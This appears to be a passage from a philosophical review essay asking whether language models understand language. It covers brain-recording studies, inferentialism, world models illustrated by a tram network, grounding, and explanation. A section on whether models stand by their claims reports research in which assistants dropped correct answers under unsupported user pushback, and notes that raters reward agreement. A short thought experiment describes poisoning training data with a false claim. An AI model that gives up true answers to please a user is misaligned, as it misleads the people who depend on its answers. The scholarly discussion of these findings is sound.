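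Goldstein and colleagues' result has also been questioned. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, point out that neighbouring words are not independent. While someone is still processing "fish" in "fish and chips", their brain activity carries information about "fish". Since "chips" often comes soon after "fish", a vector for "chips" can help to predict that activity even if the brain has predicted nothing. Goldstein and colleagues had tried to exclude this, for instance by removing information about the previous word, but Antonello (2026), in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, agrees that the structure of language may produce the apparent signal. The same explanation might cover the result about wrong guesses, because GPT-2's guesses also depend on the preceding words.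 These objections don't show that the brain doesn't predict, but they do remove some of the most direct evidence that it predicts the next word.

Newer studies point in both directions. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) reports that the order of a model's layers corresponds to the timing of brain responses. But Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, put 146 comparisons through strict controls, and none survived. In one of the datasets, one brain recording did match another, so the method can detect a real similarity. This is a single-author preprint with a very demanding definition of success, and I wouldn't put much weight on it alone. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) found that scrambled data or noise could reproduce 83–92% of a brain score, though a small effect specific to the brain remained.

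The strong form therefore gets little support from brain recordings at present. The weak form never depended on them.

### Judging models by the standard for people

Parity can also mean holding people and machines to the same standard of evidence. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current AI systems have general intelligence. They write that with other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). People credit one another with understanding based on what they say and do, and Chen and his co-authors think the same should apply to machines.

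The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in the discussion on Daily Nous that the inference depends on what else we know. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but it wouldn't be if many people were making convincing imitations. Behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in a person partly because we know other people produce it in roughly the way we do. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that developers optimize models to produce the signs of thought, so it is circular to use those signs as the test. This is a serious problem when the evidence is friendly conversation, but much less of one when the evidence is a program that has to run.

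Maudlin is right that identical behaviour can be weaker evidence of understanding in a machine than in a person. That is a reason to look for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the machine lacks understanding. Researchers don't have to rely on behaviour alone, as we usually do with each other, because they can examine a model's internal activity far more freely than a person's.

The case for judging people and models by the same standard is stronger when it comes to mistakes. One invalid argument is that all dogs are animals and some animals are pets, so some dogs are pets. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, as replacing "pets" with "snakes" shows. Psychologists call the influence of belief on judgements of validity a content effect. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that both people and models reason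 worse when logic and belief conflict.

People make many errors of this general kind, and van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) observe in *Large Language Models* that we don't usually conclude from them that people can't think. So an error of this kind can't by itself show that a model doesn't understand. The shared weakness also doesn't show that people and models share a mechanism, because models learn from text written by people who reason this way and could pick up the pattern without sharing its cause. The same objection applies to Hinton's comparison of models' fabrications to human memory, which he says also generates plausible accounts instead of retrieving stored ones.

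### Do the differences matter?

Critics of parity point to several differences between people and models. Some concern understanding itself, and others concern only how a system acquired it.

Models learn from orders of magnitude more words than any child encounters. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 10,000 years to read Llama 2's training text. The *Nature* commentary answers that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. That seems right, and it means the amount of text concerns how a model learned rather than what it can now do. But the amount still affects how much test results can show, because the more text a model was trained on, the more likely it is that a test question resembles something in that text.

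Perception and action are harder to set aside. A person can test what she expects of a cup by picking it up, and Farrell says models lack this kind of test. Chen and his co-authors reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. But the alien presumably has surroundings of its own, and Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, says the point of demanding a body is the feedback it gives, not the body itself. Whether lacking that feedback matters depends on what is being understood. If knowing what "cup" refers to requires some contact with cups, the lack affects understanding itself. For arithmetic, it probably affects only how one learns.

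The commentary concedes that current models don't form independent goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when someone asked. A librarian who spoke only when asked could still understand every question. Goals matter more to whether a model means anything by its replies, since an intent to communicate is a kind of goal.

Finally, people and models may predict different things. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, analysed brain scans of 304 people listening to short stories. Models matched the brain recordings better when the researchers added predictions that reached further ahead than the next word. This counts against the second premise of the strong form, which requires people and models to make the same kind of prediction. A model can still grasp more than the next token, because predicting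 "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" requires some record of the plural "keys". How much else a model must represent to predict well is a question about what it learns in training.

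## Understanding as grasp of how concepts connect

To predict text well, a model has to learn a lot about how words go together, such as what people tend to say after someone borrows a ladder. According to one family of theories, understanding a word or a subject means mastering connections like these. If such a theory is right, a system could gain understanding by learning these connections from text alone.

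### Roles, commitments and bodies of information

Conceptual role semantics, which Ned Block and Gilbert Harman developed in the 1980s, is the view that a concept gets its meaning from its role in a mind: which thoughts lead to it, which thoughts it leads to, and how it combines with other concepts. Block's example is the equation f = ma, which relates force, mass and acceleration without exactly defining any of them. Most people who use the equation have only a hazy idea of what mass ultimately is, but their thoughts about mass still mean something.

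Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which builds on the work of Wilfrid Sellars, makes a similar claim about public language. As *Elenchus* (2026) summarizes it, a sentence gets its meaning from its place in reasoning, that is, from which claims support it, which it supports and which it rules out. Many of these inferences depend on what the words mean rather than on logical form, as when "It is raining" supports "the streets will be wet." Sellars called such inferences material.

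Brandom adds that speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which he calls scorekeeping. Someone who says that an apple is red undertakes a commitment that rules out also claiming that it is green, and a listener can ask what entitles her to say it is red. Brandom imagines a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot has the connection to the world that Bender and Koller's octopus lacks, but Brandom denies that it has the concept of red, because it isn't ready to infer that the thing is coloured or to rule out that it is green.

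Both theories make connections central, but for Block and Harman these connections depend on how a mind actually works, while for Brandom they depend on what a speaker ought to accept and answer for. A language model could therefore meet Block's conditions but not Brandom's.

Jonathan Kvanvig applied a related idea to whole subjects in his 2003 book *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*. He argued that a person can know many unrelated facts but understands a subject only when she grasps how the pieces of information explain and support one another. In one example, a reader can correctly answer all sorts of questions about how the Comanche came to dominate the southern plains of North America. In his view, she understands the subject even if she was just lucky that her book was accurate. This helps those who argue that language models understand, since it implies that an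 odd way of acquiring information needn't rule out understanding. But the reader must still grasp the links between the pieces of information, and producing a correct list of those links might not be enough.

### What it takes to understand "borrow"

Suppose someone says that Ana borrowed Ben's ladder. The table lists the main links a competent speaker has mastered, where a learner could find them in text, and how a researcher might test a model on each.

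| Link | In Ana's case | Where text shows it | Possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What entitles one to say it | Ben let Ana take the ladder for a while and expects it back | Stories in which someone asks to borrow a thing and the owner agrees | Describe the handover without the verb and ask which verb fits |
| What follows | Ben lent it, he still owns it, and Ana ought to return it | Promises to bring things back, complaints about neighbours who didn't | Ask whether Ana may sell the ladder |
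| What it excludes | Ana bought the ladder, stole it or already owned it | "I didn't steal it, I borrowed it" | Add that Ben had sold her the ladder the day before, and ask whether the story still makes sense |
| Where the usual links lapse | A neighbour who borrows sugar returns different sugar, and a language that borrows a word returns nothing | Domestic stories, histories of English | Ask when English has to give "ballet" back to French |
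| Links to seeing and doing | Recognizing a loan when it happens, carrying the ladder home | Only descriptions | Requires a camera and some way to act |

Writers rarely state that a borrower doesn't own what she borrows, but text shows it indirectly, since people write about borrowed ladders differently from bought ones. Simple statistics about neighbouring words would not be enough to learn this. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* describes the distributional hypothesis, an old idea in linguistics that words found in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Borrow" and "lend" appear in very similar contexts, but they swap which person owns the thing and which must return it. If Ana lent Ben a ladder, a model has to keep track of those roles to predict which of them will ask for it back.

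A test of these links should use new people, unusual objects and combinations that nobody is likely to have written about. It should also put related questions in separate conversations, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer. Even then, success on the first four rows would show only that the model gives the answers that the links require. The objections are about whether this amounts to mastering the links.

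### The case that models qualify

The best-known argument that models understand in this sense is Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that Bender and Koller wrongly assume that reference determines meaning. The word "justice" is meaningful even though there is no object to point at. People can also think about things that don't exist, such as an aphid-sized accordion or a perpetual motion machine, and can reason that a king of San Francisco would live in the Presidio.

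Concrete words raise the same problem. A country could make its postage stamps from clear glass or sell stamps that exist only online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word "stamp" has considered all these cases. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that people classify them by role: roughly, a stamp is something one pays for and attaches to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, everyone knew at once that they could use them to buy stamps.

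These examples show that a list of referents can't be what people learn when they learn a word. Reference may still play a part, and Piantadosi and Hill treat it as one optional aspect of a word's role, important for some concepts and irrelevant to others. On their view, the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what coconuts look like, but may know other parts.

They also need a reason to think that text contains enough information about the roles. They argue that people's concepts generated the text, so a learner may be able to infer those concepts from it, much as astronomers inferred a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite a mathematical result showing that a record of one quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system that changes over time. Another example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of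 proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. These analogies make it plausible that prediction can uncover hidden structure, though they can't show which structures a language model has found.

Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence from the models themselves. In one example, researchers aligned the word vectors of two languages using only the relations among the words within each language, and could then translate between them without knowing in advance which words matched. Bender and Koller had said that success of this kind would seem to contradict their argument. The result shows that the pattern of relations around a word can be distinctive enough to identify its counterpart in another language, as one would expect if text records conceptual roles. But it matches words with words, and a sceptic can still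 ask what connects either word to a thing. Piantadosi and Hill also cite the brain-recording studies of Schrimpf and Goldstein, but later reanalyses have greatly weakened that part of their case.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that Brandom's inferentialism suits language models because it explains meaning without starting from reference or from a speaker's private intentions. Ryan Simonelli goes further in "Sapience without sentience" (2026), proposing that a system could have sapience without sentience, which many philosophers assume is impossible. In Brandom's vocabulary, sapience is the capacity to grasp concepts through their inferential links, and sentience is conscious awareness.

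Pete Wolfendale takes a more cautious position in an essay against critics who, like John Searle, think computers manipulate symbols without meaning. According to a summary of the essay, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*, Wolfendale agrees that current models have no beliefs or intentions, but compares their outputs to rumours. A rumour may have no single author who meant it, yet people can interpret it, question it and trace it to its sources. This is a good reason to call the outputs meaningful, but a weaker reason to say that the model understands them, because a rumour can be meaningful without any understanding of its own.

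### Does correlation amount to inference?

The words "doctor" and "nurse" often occur together, but being a doctor does not imply being a nurse. Millière and Buckner regard this gap between co-occurrence and inference as the most serious difficulty for the conceptual-role defence. They write that it is unclear whether the correlations a model learns amount to inferential roles or only simulate them.

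Whether a language model grasps how concepts connect depends partly on what an inference is. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses Paul Boghossian's account, on which a thinker infers a conclusion from premises only if she takes the premises to support it. Boghossian denies that this requires her to have thoughts about her own thoughts. The paper argues that someone who mistakes a bad reason for a good one is still inferring, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing. Mistakes in a model's reasoning would therefore not show that it makes no inferences.

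Part of the objection repeats the redescription fallacy, because correlations in the training text don't show what the trained model computes. Given a text in which Ana asks to borrow a ladder and Ben refuses, a model that merely associated "borrow" with "return" would still answer that Ana must return the ladder. A model that changes its answer when the premise changes, and does so across many unfamiliar cases, is doing something closer to inference. Piantadosi and Hill therefore say that only the relations among a system's internal states can show which roles it has learned, and researchers can investigate those relations.

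No such finding would satisfy Sambrotta (2026). His *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* relies on a distinction that Brandom took from Wittgenstein, between conforming to a rule and following it. A chess piece that fell off a shelf and landed on a legal square would conform to the rules of chess without following them. Sambrotta argues that models likewise conform to inferential patterns, however intricate, without treating any inference as correct or incorrect. In his view, they lack a normative status that better performance can't give them.

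### A speaker whom nobody holds to its word

A person who says something false may have to explain herself, take it back or be trusted less. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that this relationship is one-way with language models. Their outputs enter people's scorekeeping, but the models keep no score themselves. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that when a model states a claim more strongly than the evidence warrants, readers will use the claim in their own reasoning, and the model will never have to answer for the result.

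Arai and Tsugawa reply that post-training does hold models to a standard. Human raters prefer some outputs to others, and the training adjusts the model accordingly, so low ratings act as a kind of sanction. Sambrotta answers that people who correct a child treat her as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it, whereas feedback during training only recalibrates which words the system produces. This difference is real, since a dog trainer also rewards and corrects a dog without anyone thinking it has made a claim.

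It is less clear that understanding requires other people to hold a speaker responsible for what she says. A castaway writing a diary that nobody will read still understands what she writes. An inferentialist can say that she learned to answer for her claims before the shipwreck and now holds herself to them. But then what matters is whether a system holds itself to its own claims by drawing their consequences, noticing conflicts and giving up a claim for a reason. At least the outward behavior can be tested. Whether a model's outputs count as assertions at all is a separate question about speech acts.

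### If every connection matters

Ana believes that borrowing from a library is free, and Ben believes that it costs money. If the meaning of "borrow" depends on all its connections, they seem to mean different things by the word, and Ana's meaning will change when she reads the library's price list. This problem, which philosophers call holism, would be especially awkward for language models, because each adjustment to the weights could change every meaning in the system, and no model would share a concept with its users.

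Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a related objection. Someone might infer from "this is a brown cow" that the animal is dangerous, but that inference depends on a belief about brown cows, not on the meanings of "brown" and "cow". A theory that counts the inference as part of the meaning confuses what words mean with what people believe. Arai and Tsugawa answer with an argument from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that anyone can cleanly separate truths of meaning from truths of fact. They add that language models learn "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way.

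That reply helps against Fodor and Lepore but makes the problem of holism worse, because without a line between beliefs that are part of a word's meaning and beliefs that aren't, any belief could be part of it. A better answer is to stop requiring that two speakers have exactly the same concept. Piantadosi and Hill observe that "water" meant something before anyone knew about H₂O, and that the discovery enriched the existing concept. If concepts only need sufficiently similar roles to be shared, a model and a person could share the concept "borrow" despite many differences. There is no agreed way to measure that similarity. But people's beliefs differ too, so holism is a problem for the whole theory and gives no special reason to exclude machines.

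### The links to perception and action

Millière and Buckner point out that in Block's original theory, concepts mediate between sensory input and bodily action. Harman's version also included relations to things in the world. Someone who cites Block or Harman in support of a text-only model therefore leaves out part of the theory.

Simonelli's *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (2023) distinguishes two versions of inferentialism. "Strong" inferentialism, the view that most readers attribute to Brandom, includes rules that connect perceptions to sentences and sentences to actions. "Hyper-inferentialism", which Simonelli defends, allows only rules that connect sentences to other sentences. If hyper-inferentialism is true, text contains every kind of link that meaning requires, but if strong inferentialism is true, a text-only model can have at most some of them.

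How much this matters varies from word to word. Someone who had never seen colours could learn that scarlet things are red, that they aren't green, and that cardinals wear scarlet. She couldn't pick out a scarlet thread, and most people would say that she was missing part of what "scarlet" means. Someone who learned only from words would miss less of the meaning of "borrow" and almost none of the meaning of "prime number". Piantadosi and Hill report that text-trained models recover important parts of the geometry of colour, so even for "scarlet", text supplies more of the connections than one might expect. Assistants that process images and run code have some of the connections that text-only models lack, though Block had in mind a creature that perceives its surroundings and acts in them.

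A system without perception is also easier to mislead. Arai and Tsugawa imagine replacing "Apples are red" throughout the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored". A model would probably learn the false claim, whereas a person could check it by looking at an apple. The replacement would conflict with every passage that compares a blushing face to an apple, so a thorough deception would require a lot of rewriting. But if someone did it all, a model that learned only from the text could not detect the error.

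### Do models stand by what they have said?

*Taking nonlogical concepts seriously*, which draws on recent work by Brandom and Ulf Hlobil, holds that premises imply a conclusion when it is incoherent to accept all the premises and reject the conclusion. This suggests a test in which researchers ask a model to accept the premises and see whether it then rejects the conclusion. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) extends the idea to everyday claims. For example, anyone who says that Paris is the capital of France is also committed to the claims that France is a sovereign country and that Paris is a city in France. The paper proposes using such commitments to measure a model's "epistemic stability".

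In a well-known 2023 study, Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues asked models a question and then separately asked them whether their own answer was correct. GPT-4's responses were consistent only 76% of the time. In one example, ChatGPT gave 15 as the sum of 7 and 8 and then responded that 7 + 8 = 15 was false. If a person did this regularly, we would have good reason to doubt that they understood "plus".

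Lukas Berglund and colleagues found a different weakness, which they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parent's name, it could name the child in only 33%. Models could draw the reverse conclusion when the original fact was in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 had no grasp of how "parent" and "child" are related. It failed to retrieve a fact stored in its weights. People also find some facts easier to recall in one direction, though rarely to this extent. On Kvanvig's account, the result still counts against understanding the subject, since the model had the information but couldn't use an obvious link.

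For an inferentialist, the most damaging evidence is that assistants often abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found this when they had assistants answer factual questions and then had the user object, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. The user had given no reason for the objection, so the assistants were still entitled to their claims.

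These rates are years out of date and shouldn't be used to judge current assistants. People contradict themselves too, and some give in when a confident person objects. But Sharma and colleagues also found that human raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's views. This is a problem for Arai and Tsugawa's comparison of ratings to sanctions, because raters who reward agreement teach a model to give up its claims when someone is displeased, whether or not that person gives a reason.

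## Understanding as having a model of a domain

Inferential role theories explain understanding in terms of the connections among concepts. On another view, a system understands a domain, such as a board game or a city's tram network, if it has an internal model that matches the domain and it can use that model to predict what will happen.

The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea its classic form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He suggested that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, so they can try out an action before taking it. The model needn't look like the real thing. One of Craik's examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine whose pulleys move in a pattern that matches the tides.

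In 2023 the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul used a similar idea to ask what language models know. They credited the models with instrumental knowledge, which comes from being able to do a task such as predicting text. They contrasted this with worldly knowledge, which draws on structured models of the world, and asked how much worldly knowledge a language model could recover.

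People who share this view of understanding can still disagree about language models. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, quote the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who was comfortable saying that language models understand the world to some extent because he believed they build models of it. They also quote Javier Del Ser and colleagues, who think that large models have no world models and rely solely on statistical associations.

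### What makes a state a representation

Engineers often use "representation" for any internal activity that correlates with a feature of the input, but philosophers usually require more. According to Millière and Buckner, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, meaning that the thing reliably causes the state. The system must also use that information to produce its behaviour, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. Suppose flies cause a certain state in a frog's brain, but bees occasionally cause it too. If the state represented whatever causes it, it would represent flies-or-bees, and the frog could never mistake a bee for a fly.

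A toy example shows how a system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A tram network has six stops: Airport, Bridge, Castle, Docks, Exchange and Fairground. Trams connect each stop to the next in that order, and an extra track joins Bridge to Exchange. A computer finds routes for passengers. It also has fifteen spare memory cells, one for each pair of stops. Stray current from the tracks accidentally sets a cell to 1 while trams are running directly between its two stops, and to 0 otherwise.

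At first the computer answers from a stored list of routes and never reads the cells. An engineer could read the whole tram network from the cells, much as a researcher uses a probe to read a feature from a language model. But if she set every cell to 0, the computer's answers would stay the same.

Then a programming error makes the computer search the cells for the shortest route. For a trip from Airport to Fairground, it suggests a route through Bridge and Exchange. If the engineer sets the Bridge–Exchange cell to 0, the suggested route also passes through Castle and Docks, so the computer is clearly using the information in the cells.

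One day the trams between Bridge and Exchange stop running, but a maintenance vehicle on the track produces the same stray current. The cell stays at 1, and passengers wait for a tram that never comes. The cell was wrong if it stands for running trams, but accurate if it stands for current in the track. Because the arrangement is an accident, nothing determines which of these it stands for.

Now suppose the engineers discover the slip, compare several ways of finding routes, and keep this one because the cells track which trams are running. That tracking becomes the cells' function, and the maintenance vehicle causes one cell to fail at it. The cells now represent the network and can misrepresent it. Evolution and neural network training can similarly give a state a function by preserving it for what it does.

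Once researchers know what a state does, they can check whether it caused a particular mistake. The engineer reads the Bridge–Exchange cell, finds a 1 and changes it to 0. If the computer then gives a good route, the cell's false value explains the bad advice. If it doesn't, the fault is probably elsewhere, perhaps in the search program. Millière and Buckner describe the same test for a language model that gives a singular subject a plural verb.

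Some accounts of representation don't derive a state's function from its history. Buckner, for example, has proposed elsewhere that a state represents whatever the system's own error correction would make it a better indicator of. Some researchers use a much stricter definition, reserving "representation" for states that figure in conscious, deliberate thought such as planning and imagining, which excludes language models without any examination of their internal states.

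### World models, weak and strong

Building on Yildirim and Paul, Millière and Buckner define a minimal world model as a representation of the things, relations or processes in a system's environment that preserves their structure and affects what the system does. A representation preserves structure when relations among the system's internal states mirror relations in the domain, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. This requirement is weak on its own, because with enough ingenuity one can match almost any complicated thing to any other, so the system's success must also depend on the match. The tram cells meet this definition once the engineers have adopted them.

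A stronger sense requires the model to be globally coherent, meaning that it respects the constraints of the whole domain, such as the fact that a two-way track is open in both directions or in neither. Suppose the computer kept a separate set of cells for each starting point, and Bridge–Exchange was open in the set for Airport but closed in the set for Fairground. Most of its routes might still be fine, but it would send a passenger out one way and back by a needlessly longer one. Researchers dispute whether even Othello-GPT, a small network trained on records of a board game, has a globally coherent model.

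Another strong sense requires that the system can run the model offline, meaning separately from current events. While every tram was still running, the tram computer could copy its cells, set Bridge–Exchange to 0 in the copy and find that closing the link would lengthen the trip from Airport to Fairground from three links to five. It could also find that closing Castle–Docks instead would not lengthen the trip. Craik had this use in mind. Coherence doesn't guarantee it, because a system could have a coherent map and use it only to find the next passenger's route.

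Gupta and Pruthi use yet another definition, which requires a world model to track objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. The tram cells contain no such rules, since nothing in them predicts when a closed link will reopen. So someone who reports that a network "has a world model" may be claiming much less than a reader assumes.

### How training could give a state its job

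A language model learns from text, so even a state that tracks the trams may have survived training only because it helped to predict the word "tram". Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether such a state can be about anything outside language. Harnad had raised this problem for systems that manipulate symbols, and it also applies to networks that compute with vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call "grounding", including connections to the senses and to bodily movement. They argue that the problem is essentially about referential grounding, the connection between a representation and what it represents.

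Their solution requires a state to carry information about something in the world and to have been selected because it carries that information. Text can supply the information, though only indirectly, because people who see and ride trams write about them.

It is harder to see how predicting text could give a state the function of tracking the world, a doubt Millière and Buckner attribute to the philosopher Patrick Butlin. If most writers in a body of text wrongly name Sydney as the capital of Australia, a state that raises the probability of "Sydney" will lower the loss, so training will tend to preserve it. The state is doing what training selected it to do, even though the capital is Canberra, so its function seems to be tracking what people write.

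Coelho Mollo and Millière think post-training can change this. If developers reward factual accuracy, naming Sydney as Australia's capital counts as a failure because the capital is Canberra. Training keeps the states that lead to "Canberra" because they carry information about the world, so carrying that information becomes their function, which it apparently wasn't under next-token prediction.

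However, raters can reward only what they believe is accurate, and Sharma and colleagues found that some also prefer answers that agree with the user. As with the frog, then, a state's function might be to track what raters approve of, and in ordinary cases nothing would distinguish this from tracking the truth. Rewards from a running program or a proof checker don't depend on a rater's opinion, but they test facts about code and proofs, not about Australia. The argument from post-training is therefore plausible for some subjects and much less secure for others.

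When Coelho Mollo and Millière summarized their argument on the Brains Blog, two readers objected that it proves too little. Wolfgang Stegemann wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that an industrial controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature, also has internal states that people selected because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept both comparisons, because they claim only that some of a model's states are about the world and expressly deny that this entails understanding. But the comparisons make it hard to treat representation alone as enough for understanding.

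*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) considers whether models might be just as successful without referential grounding. In the tram case, a stored list of routes works as well as the cells until a link closes, so success on familiar questions can't establish that a model has grounding.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that next-token prediction is sometimes enough. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game does better if it tracks the position, because the position determines which moves are legal. Board games are an unusually favourable case, though, because a complete record of the moves determines the exact position, whereas a newspaper's reports about trams leave open which ones are running.

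If this account is right, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. A network that processes images may track only patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot doesn't change what the model's states were selected to do. Newer robot systems are better candidates for grounding, since their training rewards actions that bring about the intended result. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that what a trained network represents may not correspond to human concepts. It might divide a domain in a way that works for prediction or reward but no person would find natural, and a probe for "tram" or "stop" could then fail to detect the network's model of the domain.

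### Falling dominoes and Bohr's atom

Even if a system uses an accurate model of a domain, the model may leave out something that a person who understood the domain would grasp. Gupta and Pruthi begin with a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, in which chains of spring-loaded dominoes form a computer. To test whether a number is prime, someone places that many dominoes in an input stretch and tips the first. Signals run through the network, testing the number for divisors. If the network finds a divisor, dominoes fall along a "divisor stretch", and if not, they fall along a "prime stretch".

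Suppose the input is 641, and someone asks why a certain domino in the divisor stretch never falls. A model that tracks every domino can predict this and give the immediate cause, which is that no neighbouring domino hit it. The neighbours stayed up because their own neighbours did, and so on. The informative answer is that 641 is prime. A person who understands this knows, without simulating anything, that a working machine with a different layout would leave its divisor stretch standing too.

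Their other physical example is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. When an electron jumps to a lower orbit, the atom emits light whose frequency depends on the difference in energy. In hydrogen, a jump from the third orbit to the second produces red light at about 656 nanometres. One could picture or simulate these jumps without knowing why Bohr restricted the orbits. He wanted to explain why heated gases emit light in sharp lines, when classical physics predicted a continuous spectrum. Gupta and Pruthi follow Karl Popper in holding that a person who doesn't know what problem a theory was meant to solve doesn't understand it as a solution.

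The domino case is the stronger of these arguments because it concerns a question about the dominoes themselves that a complete model of their movements doesn't answer satisfactorily. The Bohr case is about understanding a theory rather than what the theory describes. A student who could work out the spectrum of hydrogen from the orbits, but had never heard why Bohr introduced them, would be missing something about Bohr's reasoning. It is less clear that she would be missing anything about hydrogen. Gupta and Pruthi make a related argument about proofs, based on the difference between checking each step and seeing why the proof works.

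An obvious response is to add the missing facts to the model, such as a state for "641 is prime" that is connected to the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi reply that this would make the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders could add another abstract state whenever a world model failed to capture some piece of understanding. They think the response amounts to saying that "world models can capture understanding if we put understanding into the states".

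This reply works against the general claim that understanding is having a world model, if "world model" can mean anything, but not against a specific claim about a particular network, which could be tested and turn out to be false. Researchers could look for a state that tracks whether the input is prime, change it, and see whether the network's predictions about the divisor stretch change as expected. Gupta and Pruthi think that world models are an inadequate account of understanding, but that AI systems might still achieve it by other means.

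### Using a map and making one

Adding abstract facts to a model would not show that the system could have discovered them. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) describes two systems that hold the same accurate map of six places and run the same route-finding program. Both can discover routes that the mapmaker never thought of. They then receive reports of which of the fifteen possible connections exist in another network. One system records them as a new map, while the other keeps its old one. No question about the original network, however difficult, could have revealed this difference.

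Wu distinguishes several achievements that people tend to treat as one when they say a system "learned" something. The table applies these distinctions to the tram computer.

| What the computer has shown it can do | What this leaves open |
|---|---|
| Track which trams are running in varied conditions | Whether it can learn to track something new, such as crowding |
| Find routes on its map | Whether it can work out a map of another city |
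| Use a new map when someone supplies all the links | Whether it can infer the links from passengers' accounts of their trips |
| Infer the links from those accounts | Whether it can choose which passengers to ask |
| Keep the new map until tomorrow | Whether it can keep it after someone clears its memory |

For language models, the difference between using a representation and acquiring one is easy to overlook because training and use are separate. If training produces a network with a model of a game, that representation was acquired during training. This doesn't establish that the finished network could work out the rules of a different game from a few examples. Its fixed weights don't rule this out, though, since some networks can learn from examples in their input without changing their weights. Wu is making a point about what can be inferred, not claiming that real models lack these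 abilities.

Understanding something also doesn't require having discovered it. Most people who understand a tram map have never surveyed a city, and most people who understand gravity learned about it from someone else. Gopnik and Farrell highlight the same difference between receiving results and discovering them when they compare language models to libraries. If models are poor at discovery, that will be a serious limitation, but they could still understand what they have received.

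### Is a world model necessary, sufficient or only evidence?

A minimal world model is not sufficient for understanding in any demanding sense. The tram computer has one, and can also plan if given a scratch copy of its cells, but it has no information about what trams are for. One could consistently say that it understands the connections between six stops and nothing else, but a car's navigation system would then understand the road network in the same sense, and few people who ask whether language models understand the world mean that. As the domino case shows, a system could also predict everything in a domain and still be unable to explain why some of it happens.

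Some researchers deny that a world model is necessary. *Asymmetric Communication* recalls Rodney Brooks's proposal to build intelligent behaviour with no internal representations. A traveller can get around a transport network without a map by reading the signs at each stop. But she can't work out from home what would happen if a link closed. That kind of understanding seems to require a model, unless someone has stored the answer in advance.

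For other subjects, requiring a world model may not conflict with requiring inferential connections. If Ana borrows Ben's ladder, a system could understand what follows by keeping track of who owns the ladder and who has it. That record would be a small model of the situation, and it would also support the inference that Ana has no right to sell the ladder.

A world model is better evidence of understanding because it can justify confidence in untested answers. Wu shows how this works for route-finding. The program searches all the stops one link away, then all those two links away, and so on, so the first route it finds to any stop must be among the shortest. An engineer who has checked the map and the program can therefore trust every route between the six stops without trying them all. Her confidence should not extend to fares, delays, or why the city built a track from Bridge to Exchange.

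## Understanding as the ability to explain and to answer what-if questions

A perfect tram map does not explain why the city built a track from Bridge to Exchange. Many philosophers think "why" questions like this are the real test of understanding. On their view, someone understands why something is so if she can explain it and answer what-if questions about what would have happened if some factor had been different.

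This view treats understanding as an ability, not a feeling. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) recounts that Carl Hempel, who shaped the modern philosophy of explanation, considered understanding a subjective by-product of science and irrelevant to philosophy. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to how well someone understands. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people rated their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets lower after trying to explain how the devices work. This suggests that trying to explain something is a better test of understanding than the feeling, and other people can check the explanation.

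### What someone who understands why can do

Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, repeats a standard example in which a child learns from an adult that faulty wiring caused a house fire. She knows why the house burned down, but she can't explain how faulty wiring starts a fire or say whether switching off the power would have prevented it.

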